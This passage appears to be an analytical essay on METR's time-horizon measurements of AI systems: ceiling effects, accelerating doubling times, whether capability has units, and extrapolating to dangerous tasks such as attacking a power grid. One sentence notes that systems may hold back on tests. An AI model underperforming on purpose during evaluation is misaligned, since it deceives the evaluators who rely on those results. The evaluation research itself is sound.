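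To separate the effect of length from the effects of features that accompany it, researchers could lengthen a task by adding steps of a kind the system already handles, then compare it with a task of the original length in which one step needs an obscure method. Each step would need to depend on the one before, because METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. If success fell sharply with the added steps but hardly at all with the obscure method, length itself would be a cause of failure.

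### Running out of long tasks

An estimate of the horizon needs some tasks that the system usually fails, and by 2026 METR had few left. METR's 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the estimate fell from 12 hours to about 7, mainly because the system had done very well on four public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

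In another check, METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's estimated horizon fell to 9 hours, even though its results had improved. Failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50 percent at a longer task length.

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. It estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

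On November 20, 2026, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. AI systems continued to improve exponentially on some capabilities but did less well where success required judgment. METR asked the systems to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

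Adding longer tasks may not restore the old measure of time horizons in human hours, because timing people on tasks that take weeks is slow and expensive. A reply to the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* discusses cheaper methods, such as training AI judges to estimate difficulty, but notes that many of them would not give results in human hours. METR might then be able to tell whether AI makes researchers ten times as productive, but not whether a system's horizon exceeds 200 hours.

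### The growth trend

METR's best-known chart plots each system's horizon against its release date, and the points rise roughly exponentially. This trend is separate from the relation between task length and success. The fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.6 describes how well that one system does on tasks of different lengths. The trend describes what developers have built, so it depends on their spending, computing power and ideas, and would end if they stopped training new systems. As Nguyen and Fithian note, the horizons are estimated without using release dates.

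Uncertainty about how long tasks take people affects the trend less than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes people half as long as METR estimates, all the horizons halve, but the doubling time stays the same.

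But the doubling time has shortened. Lee gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). That is 3.3 doublings in the first 21 months, or one every 6.3 months, and 4.2 in the next 14 months, or one every 3.4 months. These are noisy estimates for only three systems, but METR's fuller data show a similar change. METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months, and *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since.

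Epoch AI found an acceleration in its Capabilities Index at about the same time, in 2024. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, offers a reason why the agreement between the two measures might not strengthen either one. Reasoning models appeared in 2024, and so did many new benchmarks for reasoning, mathematics and programming. On average, the newer benchmarks separate strong systems from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. METR's suite combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and scores began to rise faster at about the point where systems moved from the short tasks to the longer ones. If the longer tasks also separate systems more sharply, steady progress would look like an acceleration in both measures. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a gentle slope, showed no acceleration, which fits the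 explanation.

Whichever account is right, extending the 2019–2023 trend would have predicted much shorter horizons for 2026 than METR reported. The trend may have changed again since. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of developers' computing costs. But in November 2026, after an investigation inside Anthropic, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's interval for this estimate, roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and its view that AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the speedup.

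### Whether capability has units

Comparing rates of progress requires units of capability, and Lewis argues that no existing scale provides them. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. But someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, and it would be absurd to call them 50 percent better. A score that tends to rise with ability can rank people, but it can measure how far apart they are only if equal increases in score correspond to equal increases in ability. Nobody has shown this for any measure of AI.

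In the Epoch Capabilities Index, the spacing between systems comes from the logistic curve that Epoch AI assumed. Lewis notes that a straight line with its ends cut off fits the same scores about equally well but would space the systems differently.

A model whose time horizon doubles may not be twice as capable, even though twelve hours is twice six. METR estimated horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, a gain of 426 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would have added more capability than all previous AI research combined. Lewis finds this implausible and suggests that the time a person needs multiplies with each equal step in difficulty. An adult who has forgotten most of their mathematics might need weeks with the textbooks to answer a question that a doctoral student answers in an hour, but we wouldn't say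 that the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics. On this view, exponential growth in horizons amounts to steady growth in ability.

Lewis thinks the most promising defense is that employers pay for work by the hour, so a system that can do twice as much of it is twice as valuable. But Lewis finds the link between horizons and economic value too loose to supply a unit.

The argument is persuasive against claims that one release was a bigger leap than another, or that AI in general is improving exponentially. It is much weaker against predictions about particular tasks. If we measured tasks by the square root of their length, METR's curve would change shape but still give every task the same chance of success. Zhou and colleagues' random forest uses only the order of the demand levels, so it doesn't matter whether the step from 2 to 3 equals the step from 3 to 4. The spacing matters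 when we extend a curve beyond the data, because the prediction then depends on the shape we assumed.

### Extrapolating to tasks that nobody can try

Some tasks are too dangerous to use as tests, such as shutting down a real power grid. One proposal is to measure what such a task demands, measure a system's abilities on harmless tasks, and calculate the chance that the system would succeed. Zhou and colleagues' results on left-out benchmarks give this some support, since their predictor needed no data from any system's attempts at those items. A system also has less reason to refuse harmless tasks or hold back on them.

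The calculation is most reliable when harmless tasks cover the same levels of demand as the dangerous ones. A dangerous project may take a skilled team months, and METR's suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours. The table below compares two curves for a system with a 12-hour horizon. One is METR's logistic curve with β = 0.6. The other is a Weibull curve, which engineers use to model how long parts last, with P = 0.5 raised to the power (t/12)^0.49. When METR tested several curves on held-out groups of tasks, these two types predicted about equally well.

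| Length of task | Logistic curve | Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 90% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 81% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 67% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 34% |
| 160 hours (a working month) | 17% | 8% |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 4% | 0.02% |

No realistic number of tasks under 30 hours would be enough to tell these curves apart, yet their predictions for a year-long task differ by a factor of about 200. In 100 independent attempts at such a task, the first curve implies a 99 percent chance of at least one success and the second a 2 percent chance. Both curves also assume that the relation stays smooth. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect this, since the relation already has one flat stretch and could have other flat or steep stretches among longer tasks.

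The dangerous task may also make demands that the harmless ones lack. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists ways METR's tasks differ from real work, most of which METR had already pointed out. In METR's tasks, a computer can score the results, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely tight, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. An attack on a power grid would differ in nearly all of these ways, because defenders would respond and a single error might expose the attacker. ADeLe has the same gap, since it consists of text questions and includes very little that requires interaction.

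The available evidence suggests that these differences lower success. METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds, from data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google, that the tasks AI completes there are much shorter than extrapolated horizons imply. The gap widened between June and October 2026. An extrapolation from clean tasks may therefore overstate what a system could do alone. It could also understate the danger, because an attacker can look for the weakest target and leave the hardest step to a person.

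Nobody can check an extrapolation to the dangerous task itself, but researchers can check similar extrapolations. They could fit a curve to tasks of up to four hours and record its predictions for tasks of 12 to 30 hours before running them. They could also leave out every task that involves an opponent, predict how a system will do against human defenders on an isolated network, and then hold the contest. If the predictions failed, the size and direction of the errors would show how much to distrust the same kind of extrapolation to a task that nobody can run.
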